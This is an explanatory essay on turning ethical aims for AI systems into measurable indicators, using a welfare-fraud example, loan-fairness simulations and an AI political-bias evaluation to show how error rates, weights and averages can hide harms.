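# Turning ethical goals for AI into measurable indicators, and what is lost when they are averaged

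## What an ethical KPI is, and the arithmetic it rests on

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number that an organisation tracks and uses to manage its work, usually with a target or limit. Businesses have long used KPIs for sales and delivery times. An ethical KPI measures performance against an aim such as fairness, honesty or safety. For an AI system, it is typically an error rate, a pass rate on a set of tests, or a score that combines several measurements. Companies and public agencies use these KPIs to choose between systems, decide whether a system is ready for use, and monitor it afterwards.

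Suppose a welfare office uses a system that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, and one of its aims is "do not wrongly accuse people". Even if everyone in the office shares this aim, nobody can report on it until someone defines an accusation. It could be a high score that only a clerk sees, a letter asking for bank statements, a suspended payment or a criminal charge, and each definition gives a different count. The office also has to choose whom to count (all claimants, the honest ones, or those who got a letter) and over what period. The period matters because if the system wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants a month, and each month is an independent draw, about 11% of honest claimants will get at least one false flag in a year. The true figure would probably be lower because the system would tend to flag the same unusual claims repeatedly, which is a separate problem.

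The choice of period can do damage on a larger scale. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a fault that Human Rights Watch reported in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could have both payments counted in one window, and the system would then calculate the benefit as if they earned £2,000 a month.

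Jacobs and Wallach take their vocabulary from the social sciences. A construct is a quality that one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as fairness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US courts use, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition specifies the event and the period, but it also replaces the construct with a proxy, because some people commit crimes without being arrested and police arrest some people who committed none. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement supports conclusions about its construct.

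A measurement becomes a KPI when someone attaches a standard to it. The US Office of Management and Budget, OMB (2025), requires federal agencies' performance goals to include an indicator, a target and a time period. Research on AI ethics often provides only the indicator. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 papers and found that only 26.9% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. European law does not supply the missing criteria. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. That leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and finally whoever interprets discrimination law.

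### One table for a thousand people

Suppose the office settles on the flag itself as the accusation, and counts 1,000 claimants over one year. Fifty of them have committed fraud. The system flags 135 people. Sorting everyone by what the system did and by what was true gives a confusion table:

| | Fraud present | Fraud absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
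| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. Five common rates come from the table, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of people in whom the condition is present | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
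| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (40 + 855) / 1,000 | 89.5% |
| False positive rate | Share of condition-absent people whom the system flags | 95 / 950 | 10% |
| False negative rate | Share of condition-present people whom the system misses | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | Share of flagged people in whom the condition is present | 40 / 135 | 29.6% |

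The office wrongly flagged 95 people, which is 9.5% of all claimants, 10% of honest claimants, or 70% of the people it flagged. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a toolkit for auditing systems of this kind, calls the last figure the false discovery rate. All three percentages are true, so an office that wanted to look good could publish the smallest without falsifying anything.

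Accuracy is also a poor guide here, because a system can score well on it without catching any fraud. A system that flagged nobody would be right about the 950 honest claimants and wrong about the other 50. Its accuracy would be 95%, which is higher than the real system's.

The base rate matters just as much, although it describes the population rather than the quality of the system. If the same system, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, is used in a district where 200 of 1,000 claimants have committed fraud, it catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 honest claimants. Two flags in three are then correct, instead of fewer than one in three. An office therefore cannot apply one district's target for the share of correct flags to another without checking the base rate there. The same arithmetic underlies a long dispute over fairness, because two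 groups with equal error rates but unequal base rates will generally have different shares of correct flags.

To fill in the whole table, the office has to know the truth about all 1,000 people, including the 865 the system did not flag. If it investigates only flagged claims, it can complete only the top row. It can then report what share of its flags were correct, but both error rates and the base rate stay unknown until it also investigates a random sample of the unflagged claims.

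### The threshold, and what a flag does to a person

Most such systems do not produce a yes or a no. They produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the system flags the case. Lowering it catches more fraud and accuses more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. Here is the same invented system at three settings, with the table above in the middle row:

| Threshold | People flagged | False positives | False negatives | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Flags that are correct |
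|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 333 | 285 | 2 | 30% | 4% | 71.3% | 14.4% |
| Middle | 135 | 95 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 89.5% | 29.6% |
| High | 44 | 19 | 25 | 2% | 50% | 95.6% | 56.8% |

The high setting has higher accuracy but misses half the fraud. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Those harms also determine where the threshold should be, at least when the scores are reliable probabilities. In practice, the threshold often depends on the budget. Saleiro and colleagues note that public agencies commonly have only enough staff to act on a fixed number of cases, so they rank everyone by score and work down from the top. The threshold is then the score of the last person they have time to investigate, and it falls if the agency hires more investigators.

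In the fraud example, a flag harms the person who gets it. When a flag brings help, such as a housing grant or extra medical care, the people harmed are those who should have been flagged but weren't. Saleiro and colleagues call these interventions punitive and assistive, and advise watching false positives when a flag punishes and false negatives when it assists. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a guide to testing language models for bias, adopts the same rule. *Case Study* (2020) applies the idea to a programme that offers social services to people likely to face another misdemeanour charge. A false positive there mostly wastes staff time, while a false negative leaves out someone who might have benefited.

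The division is useful but not clean. A justice agency may answer a flag with supervision or with support, and *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) makes the point that both kinds of error can be costly to the individual and to the community. Even plainly well-meant flags can hurt. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied software that warns colleges about students at risk of dropping out, and they describe how a student who is coping well can take a flag as a judgement that she does not belong, while using up an adviser's time that someone else needed. (In their paper "positive" means predicted success, so their false positive is a struggling student whom nobody contacts. Anyone comparing error rates across studies should check which outcome the authors call positive.)

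### An average is a weighted sum

Every rate so far is an average over people, and every average is a weighted sum: multiply each group's figure by a weight, where the weights add up to one, and add the results. Suppose 900 people face an error rate of 2% and 100 people face 20%. Then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are the groups' shares of the population, and using them is a decision to count every person equally. That is a reasonable principle, though there are others. Giving each group the same weight produces an error rate of 11%, and putting all the weight on the worse-off group produces 20%. Among 1,000 people, the 3.8% average means 38 errors, 18 in the large group and 20 in the small one, so a tenth of the people bear more than half of the errors.

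The weights also affect what a manager chooses to fix. If the limit is 3%, the office can comply by cutting the large group's rate from 2% to 1%, which lowers the average to 2.9% but leaves the small group's rate at 20%. Cutting the small group's rate from 20% to 11% would also lower the average to 2.9%. The KPI gives the manager no reason to prefer the second option, and the first may well be easier because the office has nine times as much data on the large group.

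Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, give a more extreme example. A classifier catches 95% of cases in a subgroup that makes up nine tenths of the cases where the condition is present, but only 10% of cases in the remaining tenth. Its overall detection rate is 86.5% if the subgroups are weighted by size and 52.5% if they are weighted equally. Across a collection of standard datasets, they found that the overall score had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on the largest subgroup of the rarer class, but only 0.19 with performance on the smallest. They warn against assuming that small groups always fare badly, since some are easy to classify.

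Machine-learning software usually offers both kinds of weighting, under the names micro-averaging (pool all the cases) and macro-averaging (average the classes equally). In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a system sorts 100 cases into three classes and gets 80 right. The micro average is 80.0%, but the macro average is 74.4% because the system correctly identifies only half the cases in one class. The unit to pool is also a choice. *aggmetrics* (2026) describes a ten-class task on which a classifier gets every case wrong but scores 80% when each case is treated as ten yes-or-no questions, one per class. Each wrong classification gets two of these questions wrong (the class it named and the class it should have named) and the other eight right.

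The weights do not always matter this much. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 40 models for genetic data, ranked the models by their average over 100 tasks and again by their average over 13 task categories. The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.988 and the same top five models. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is better overall, but much less so for someone whose task falls in a category where all the models do badly.

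### Averaging over errors and over values

A KPI can average over kinds of error as well as over people. Accuracy does this implicitly, because it counts each false positive and each false negative as one mistake, so a wrongful accusation and a missed fraud weigh the same. By that measure, the high setting in the threshold table is best, with 44 errors against 105 for the middle one. If the office instead judges one missed fraud to be as bad as 20 false accusations, the middle setting is best. Its weighted total is 295, against 325 for the low setting and 19 + 25 × 20 = 519 for the high one. An office that thought false accusations were worse than missed fraud would go back to the high setting.

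Accuracy is a widespread default, though few people would defend its assumption that all errors are equally costly. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the metrics they reported. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability. Other popular metrics also imply costs, and *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) argues for stating them openly, since changing the metric often changes which classifier looks best.

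An organisation can also average over different values. For example, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) assesses countries through 38 indicators in five dimensions, which range from labour and skills to trust and safety. An average over people adds up the same quantity for each person, but privacy and fairness have no common unit, so whoever combines them has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual for building such indices, weights are "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which can favour some dimensions unintentionally. If every indicator counts the same, a dimension with ten indicators counts twice as much as a dimension with five.

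A plain average of values also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. A system that scores 90 on privacy, 90 on reliability and 30 on fairness averages 70, the same as one that scores 70 on all three. Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root (the geometric mean) lowers the uneven system to about 62, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Where no amount of privacy could make up for unfairness, the OECD advises against both formulas and recommends methods that don't let one score offset another.

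People who work with these numbers hold roughly five overlapping views on how to use them. Those who want to quantify ethical aims argue that nobody can test or manage a principle until it is broken down into things that can be observed, as *REBAR* (2026) does for autonomous systems in four steps from principle to logged data. Those who distrust the numbers answer that a proxy can introduce the wrong it was meant to detect. In an example from *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), an employer who uses past salary to measure an employee's quality treats existing pay gaps as differences in merit. Advocates of subgroup reporting want separate figures for each group because one system can perform very unevenly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups of patients. Others would weight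 errors by the harm they do, which can vary greatly. For syphilis testing, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats a missed case as 10 to 100 times worse than needless treatment. Those who would equalise error rates hold that no group should bear more than its share of a system's mistakes. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, think this standard may suit decisions where one kind of error does particular damage, such as whether to release a defendant before trial.

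## The case for turning ethical aims into indicators

If a welfare office promises to flag no more than 2% of honest claimants in a year, an auditor can check a sample of claims to see whether it has broken the promise. Nobody could show this if the office had promised only not to accuse people wrongly. The office can also compare this year with last year, or one supplier's system with another's. A claimants' group can argue that 2% is too many, or that the office should count suspended payments instead of flags. A contract can set a penalty for exceeding the figure. Even a lenient or badly chosen number allows all of this, because people can see it and object to it.

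Without a stated standard, people usually apply an unstated one. A clerk who flags odd-looking claims by feel also misses some fraud and troubles some honest people, but nobody knows how many of each. Supporters of indicators therefore need to claim only that somebody will make the decision either way and that a written rule is easier to correct than an unwritten one, even if a number doesn't capture everything in fairness.

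*From principles to practice*, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, applies this argument to AI guidelines. Most guidelines endorse values such as justice and transparency, but people understand those words differently, so developers are unsure what to build and oversight is harder. The foundation had published nine principles of its own in 2019 and then had to find a way to get organisations to act on them.

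### From a value to an observable

Its answer was the AI Ethics Impact Group, which it set up with VDE, a German standards organisation. The group's 2020 working paper proposed the VCIO model, named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Here is one value worked all the way down:

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Names a desirable quality | Transparency |
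| Criterion | Sets a condition for meeting the value | Documentation of how the AI system operates |
| Indicator | Asks whether the system meets the criterion | "Are the characteristics of the AI system(s) documented?" |
| Observable | Gives one of several graded answers | "Yes, in full, but nobody has updated the documents since the last retraining" |

The criterion and the indicator come from a 2022 revision of the model, which Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) describe in *Implementing AI ethics*. The observable is invented. In the group's own version, each indicator has seven possible answers, so an assessor has to pick a level, and a second assessor who disagrees can say exactly where they disagree.

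The group wanted to put the results on a label like the EU's energy label for household appliances. It would rate six values separately: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. A high rating for privacy therefore could not hide a low one for justice, although someone would still have to combine many answers into a single rating for each value. The minimum acceptable rating would depend on the use. The group proposed a matrix that sorts uses into five classes by the severity of the possible harm and people's dependence on the decision. Uses in class 0 would need no regulation, while those in class 4 should not involve AI at all. When Bertelsmann Stiftung presented the model, nobody had yet tested it in practice.

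Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology later extended the VCIO model. They argue that a value describes a good state of affairs but does not prescribe any action, so they add a level of principles between values and criteria and call the result VPCIO. For example, they place the principle of awareness of misuse under the value of well-being, and the criterion that developers avoid misuse under that principle. They keep only three values (well-being, justice and understanding) and treat transparency, privacy, accountability and reliability as principles.

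Martin and colleagues developed their criteria for a robot that scouts for radiological hazards, then tried them on a face-swapping system. Some of the new criteria, such as one about uncertainty in the detection process, suit the robot better. The researchers expected this and argue that any such list needs adapting to the system being assessed. That is sensible, but it makes it harder to create a label that lets buyers compare products, because two ratings are comparable only if they use the same questions.

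### From concept to conception to metric

VCIO gives a team a way to record its choices, but the team still has to defend them. In *Measuring the right thing* (2025), the philosophers Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that publishing every available metric doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable, and the common fairness metrics generally can't all be equal across groups at once. They compare the risk of selective reporting to greenwashing, where a company reports the environmental figures that make it look good and leaves out the rest.

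The procedure has two steps and relies on a distinction between a concept, such as fairness, and a conception, which is one specific interpretation of that concept.

1. *From concept to conception.* The team asks what the concept is for in this setting, meaning what makes it worth having. They call this its normative function, which can differ from the way people actually use the word. (A society may use "justice" to punish some groups more than others, but that isn't a reason to value it.) The team then picks the conception that serves the function best.
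2. *From conception to metric.* The team works out what the conception treats as important, breaks that into parts it can measure, and gives reasons for including each part and for its weight.

In insurance, for example, the first step determines which premiums count as fair. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow this example from Baumann and Loi, who hold that insurance exists to provide solidarity. If solidarity means everyone shares all risks equally, as in some health insurance, a fair premium is the same for everybody. If it means people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, as in car insurance, a fair premium is based on expected damages, and charging men and women the same average premium would be unfair when their average risks differ.

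A concept may also need to be split into parts that are measured separately. A lottery for jobs would give every group the same chance, but most people would call it unfair because they also care about the procedure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore expect most ethical aims to need several metrics.

### Who gains from a loan

The main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to approve or refuse loans. An approval is a positive, so a false positive is a loan that the borrower can't repay, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The bank could give two groups equal approval rates, equal true positive rates (the approval rate among people who would repay) or equal false positive rates (the approval rate among people who would default).

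Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take their conception of fairness from the political philosopher John Rawls, who accepted social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. On that view, the bank should use the metric that best tracks how its loans affect the finances of the worst-off group. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say that false positives cost applicants by far the most, and conclude that the bank should equalise false positive rates. The same reasoning gives different answers in other settings. In medical diagnosis, false negatives may well be the most harmful error. In hiring, Rawls's demand for equal opportunity takes priority, so the test is whether a candidate's social background affects their chance of getting the job.

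The evidence about loans comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to simulate one round of lending to Black and white applicants. In their model a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and a refusal has no effect on average. For someone who repays with probability *p*, the expected change from a loan is

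75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150,

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. The bank has its own sum. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, its expected return is proportional to *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4, and it makes money only when *p* is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit is therefore choosier than the borrowers' own interests require, and its lending doesn't lower either group's average score.

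Requiring equal approval rates changed this, because the bank had to pick one rate for both groups. Black applicants made up only 18% of the simulated population, so the profits from white applicants mostly determined that rate. The bank approved so many Black applicants with low scores that the group's average score fell. When Liu and colleagues raised the cost of a default to ten times the profit, the bank became more cautious with everyone and the harm disappeared.

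A small invented population makes the mechanism easier to follow. A larger group has 900 people, of whom 720 are strong applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 180 are weak ones with a 50% chance. A smaller group has 30 strong applicants and 70 weak ones. With the point values above and the four-to-one cost of default, the bank's most profitable policy under each rule does this to the smaller group:

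| Rule | Loans to the smaller group | Expected defaults | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 30 | 3 | +15.8 |
| Equal approval rates | 80 | 28 | −3.0 |
| Equal true positive rates | 85 | 30 | −4.8 |
| Equal false positive rates | 58 | 17 | +5.3 |

If the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, each percentage point it adds to that rate means nine more loans to strong applicants in the larger group and one more to a weak applicant in the smaller group. The bank gains more on the nine than it loses on the one, so it raises the rate until it has approved 80% of both groups. The smaller group then gets 50 risky loans that it is better off without.

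The example also shows a gap in the argument from Rawls to equal false positive rates. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write as if the simulations had shown that this rule avoids the harm, but Liu and colleagues tested only profit alone, equal approval rates and equal true positive rates. On the credit data, equal true positive rates did no harm at either cost of default, but Liu and colleagues also proved that this rule can do harm in other populations, as it does in the table. In the example, equal false positive rates are the best of the three equalities for the smaller group, but that group does better still when the bank follows none of them, so that is the policy to choose by Rawls's standard.

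In the simulations, the researchers assumed from the start that false positives are the worst outcome. They set the penalty for a default at twice the reward for repayment and the penalty for a refusal at zero. Someone who thinks a family can lose its home or business when a loan is refused would use different values and might get a different ranking.

A critic can find the weak link only because Buijsman and Veluwenkamp wrote each link down, so none of this is an argument against the two-step procedure. They already propose that, if equal false positive rates don't serve the worst-off group, the bank should aim directly to improve that group's financial position. Liu and colleagues describe such a policy, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a cap on lost profit. This policy needs a good model of how loans affect people, which the equality rules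 don't require.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp worry that financial impact is harder to build into training than a statistical metric, though researchers had already made progress on this when they wrote. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) presented a training method that lets the user cap the probability of getting a model with unfair long-term effects. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes other methods that estimate delayed impact from observed data and use the estimate as a reward signal.

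### Testing whether a KPI measures its construct

A metric can be justified on paper and still not work as intended. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, which depends on both the number and how it is used. For example, a credit score may be good enough for predicting defaults but useless as a measure of how well a family lives.

Jacobs and Wallach, whose terms the previous section used, also take tests of validity from the social sciences. Four of these tests are practical for a proposed KPI, though reviews of published AI measures find that developers often skip them. Suppose the welfare office wants to measure wrongful accusations by "false flags per 1,000 honest claimants a year".

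A KPI has content validity if it covers the parts of the construct that matter. The office can ask claimants, clerks and welfare lawyers to list what makes a wrongful accusation bad, then mark which items the KPI would measure. The list might include a suspended payment, a visit from an investigator and four months of waiting for a decision. A count of flags measures none of these, because an error that a clerk corrects in an hour adds as much to the count as one that ends in eviction. The office could add a second KPI for the time it takes to clear someone.

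To check convergent validity, the office compares the KPI with a different measure of the same thing. It might rank its 20 districts by false flags and again by the number of successful appeals per 1,000 claimants. Similar rankings would be some reassurance, provided the two measures don't share a weakness. If the office discovers false flags only through appeals, the two will agree however many mistakes go unappealed.

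Discriminant validity requires that a KPI not change with things it isn't supposed to measure. The share of flags that are correct fails this test as a measure of a system's quality, because it rises when the same system moves to a district with more fraud. To test for this, the office lists the likely confounders (the base rate of fraud, staffing, the number of claims) and checks whether the KPI changes with any of them while the system stays the same.

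Predictive validity is how well an indicator predicts later events. The office records each district's KPI in June and writes down what it expects to happen. In December, it checks for rent arrears or requests for emergency payments among the claimants it flagged. If flagged claimants in districts with many false flags suffer no more hardship than those in other districts, either the flags do little damage or the KPI counts the wrong ones.

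These tests can show that a KPI is bad before bonuses depend on it, but they can't prove that one is valid. The office will have to judge how strong a correlation it requires.

### What the organisation did and what happened to people

A KPI can pass all four tests and still not measure what anyone wanted to know. Process KPIs measure what an organisation does, such as the share of its models it reviewed before release, while outcome KPIs measure what happens to people, such as harmful errors per 1,000 decisions. An office could review 100% of its models two years in a row while wrongful suspensions rose from three to five per 1,000 decisions.

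Thirteen technology companies make a similar distinction in the Tech KPI Working Group's *Developing Key Performance Indicators for Human Rights Programs in the Technology Sector* (2026), a guide written with help from the law firm Steptoe. They separate a programme's robustness, meaning thorough and good-faith implementation, from its effectiveness, meaning that it achieves its aim. They complain that companies, regulators and campaigners often confuse the two.

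The guide builds a KPI in three steps: picking an important part of the programme, stating its goal (which becomes the KPI), and deciding what would count as success. One sample KPI deals with governments that use a company's products to track dissidents. The company identifies the customers who need training, writes the material, delivers it to more than 90% of them, and checks that they answer more than 90% of the test questions correctly. The first three are robustness measures and the last is an effectiveness measure. Even the last measures the outcome only indirectly, since a customer can pass the test and still track dissidents.

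The companies are wary of measuring outcomes. They warn that incident counts are often misleading KPIs, because a company with good controls can still have a rogue employee, and because staff whose pay depends on the count have a reason not to report problems. They recommend tracking incidents to learn from them instead. The warning about reporting is sound, though a reader might suspect that companies prefer to be judged on their effort rather than their results. If the welfare office makes its complaints form easier to find, reported harm will go up even if actual harm goes down.

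The objection applies mainly to incidents that somebody has to report. When an AI system makes thousands of similar decisions, it is better to draw a random sample, investigate each case and estimate a rate. That works for common harms. If a serious error affects one decision in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, and the office would learn almost nothing from a clean result. For rare and severe harms, process KPIs may be all an organisation can measure in time to act on. The Tech KPI Working Group also allows one outcome to override the rest. If a company permits an overt case of child trafficking on its platform, the group may decide that the company has failed the KPI, however good its procedures were.

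### One laboratory's score for political even-handedness

AI companies now turn ethical aims into indicators themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is a fairly complete example, from the aim to the number. The company wants its Claude models to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. In terms of the two-step procedure, the concept is political bias and the conception is equal treatment of opposing requests.

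The items are 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The prompts in each pair approach the same topic from opposite sides, for example Democratic and Republican health policy. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also assessed how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often the model being tested refused to answer.

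| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly level. Newer models have since replaced the two Anthropic models in the table, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like their predecessors on bias and integrity in general.

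Anthropic used its own model to grade its own products, which could have biased the results, so it checked them with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the individual judgements of even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The two AI graders' overall scores had a correlation of 0.86, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks because it rests on a handful of models, one of which scored far below the others. The graders disagreed most about that model, Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

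Agreement between graders who follow the same instructions shows only that the grading is consistent. A proper test of convergent validity would have people on the left and the right rate the same replies. Content validity is also open to question, because the test covers single replies rather than conversations. It also rewards similar strength of evidence on both sides, which could penalise an accurate model on topics where the evidence favours one side.

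Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its previous models (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). That result came from a different test, so a buyer can't compare the two companies' claims.

The average also hides which topics a model fails on. Anthropic gave every pair equal weight, so a failure on a minor topic lowers the score as much as a failure on one that decides elections. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, and each topic has nine pairs, a model with 95% has failed about 68 of them, enough to fail every pair on seven topics. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public, and it has released the prompts and the grader's instructions,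 so anyone who prefers that version can run it.

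## The case that the number is not the aim

Changing the weights in a score such as Anthropic's wouldn't satisfy some critics of ethical KPIs. They doubt that ethics has correct answers to score a system against, they ask who got to choose the measure, and they expect any measure to lose its meaning once people have a reason to score better on it.

### Scoring answers when nobody agrees which are right

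A benchmark is a set of test items with a metric for scoring the results. It works for arithmetic because someone knows the right answers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that it can't work for ethics because there are no agreed right answers to score against.

Several researchers have proposed moral dilemmas as test items. In the most famous one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Some utilitarians would act in both cases because one death is better than five. Kantians would at least refuse to push anyone, because that treats a person as a mere means. Philosophers use these cases to bring out disagreements like this, so a developer who marks one answer as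 correct has misunderstood what the cases are for.

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A developer could score a car by how closely its choices match the players' average, but that average only records what those players say they find acceptable, which doesn't establish what a car ought to do. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in the choice, because customers might prefer a car that would never sacrifice its passenger, even if that were the right thing to do.

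The general argument has four steps:

1. Scoring a system's ethics requires a ground truth, meaning a set of correct answers to compare it with.
2. Ethics has a ground truth only if there are moral facts and people can find out what they are.
3. Philosophers disagree about this. Moral realists believe in moral facts, error theorists think all moral claims are false, and non-cognitivists think moral claims are neither true nor false because they express something like an attitude.
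4. A researcher who benchmarks ethics therefore takes a contested position for granted.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark would fail even if moral realism were true, which they don't deny. An AI system can meet endlessly many situations, they say, and no test covers all the rare ones, some of which may cause great damage.

LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics is impossible, but their argument doesn't support so strong a claim. Disagreement among philosophers leaves the benchmark's assumption unproven, but it could still be correct. Benchmarks can miss rare situations, but so can crash tests and drug trials, and people still learn from those. The welfare office can define its terms and count cases to find out whether it flagged more than 2% of honest claimants, without needing moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni's own proposal allows for this kind of measurement.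 They want developers to say that a model fits a stated set of values in a stated context, so that readers can ask whose values they are.

The objection does more damage to tests with grander names. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
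|---|---|
| Benchmarks that define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Contested definitions, among those given | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks presented with evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Benchmarks that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Roughly six in ten benchmarks had a contested definition or none (the first two rows combined). Alignment benchmarks, which test for qualities such as "harmlessness", often had contested definitions. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when they assessed 46 of the papers a second time (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

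Defenders of indicators can reply that a company should report several measures of bias if no single one is right. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this approach by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings, a version of the convergent validity check. For safety concepts, the correlations were often weak. Some of the benchmarks may be faulty, or they may measure different things under the same name. Either way, averaging them is a mistake, because it mixes in bad data or blurs a real distinction.

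BBQ is a set of questions for detecting social bias, and companies often report it as their only bias benchmark when they release a commercial model. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. A company could therefore make its model better at reasoning and report the higher BBQ score as progress on bias.

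Another reply is to stop assuming that each question has a single correct answer. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) compares a model's answers with the whole spread of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. Wording can change a model's answer, so she averages over several phrasings of each question. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model she tested came closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and was furthest from those in the Netherlands. This comparison is informative and requires no view about who is right. But a KPI usually has a target, and the survey can't determine which country, if any, the model should resemble, so whoever sets the target has to decide.

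Using several indicators therefore works only if the team states which conception each one measures. The objection then refutes the claim that a model "is ethical" or "scores 94 for ethics", but not narrower claims, such as that an office kept a promise it had defined in advance.

### Who chose the measure

Even when a benchmark measures something definite, someone decided it was worth measuring. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that such decisions give a few well-funded companies and universities power over the rest of the field. They rely on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote that ordinary institutions can produce oppression without anyone intending it.

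Their argument starts with how a prominent benchmark affects other people's work. Researchers everywhere work to raise the score, but mainly large companies can turn the improvements into products. A researcher who works on a language with few speakers gets little recognition, because most popular benchmarks test only English. Companies also have little reason to pay for data about places the tests don't cover. Kraft and co-authors analyzed 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and Western locations. Users and regulators see only the final score, and most can't check it.

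Branford and Kraft call the result an avoidable structural injustice. Most of the people involved mean well, but the large companies could change the system and haven't. The evidence that benchmark content is skewed is better than the evidence that benchmarks concentrate power. Training a leading model is so expensive that rich companies would dominate even without leaderboards. A public test can also help a small laboratory show that its model beats a famous one. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards, but they want local, recurring evaluations, with regulators providing places where the public can dispute them.

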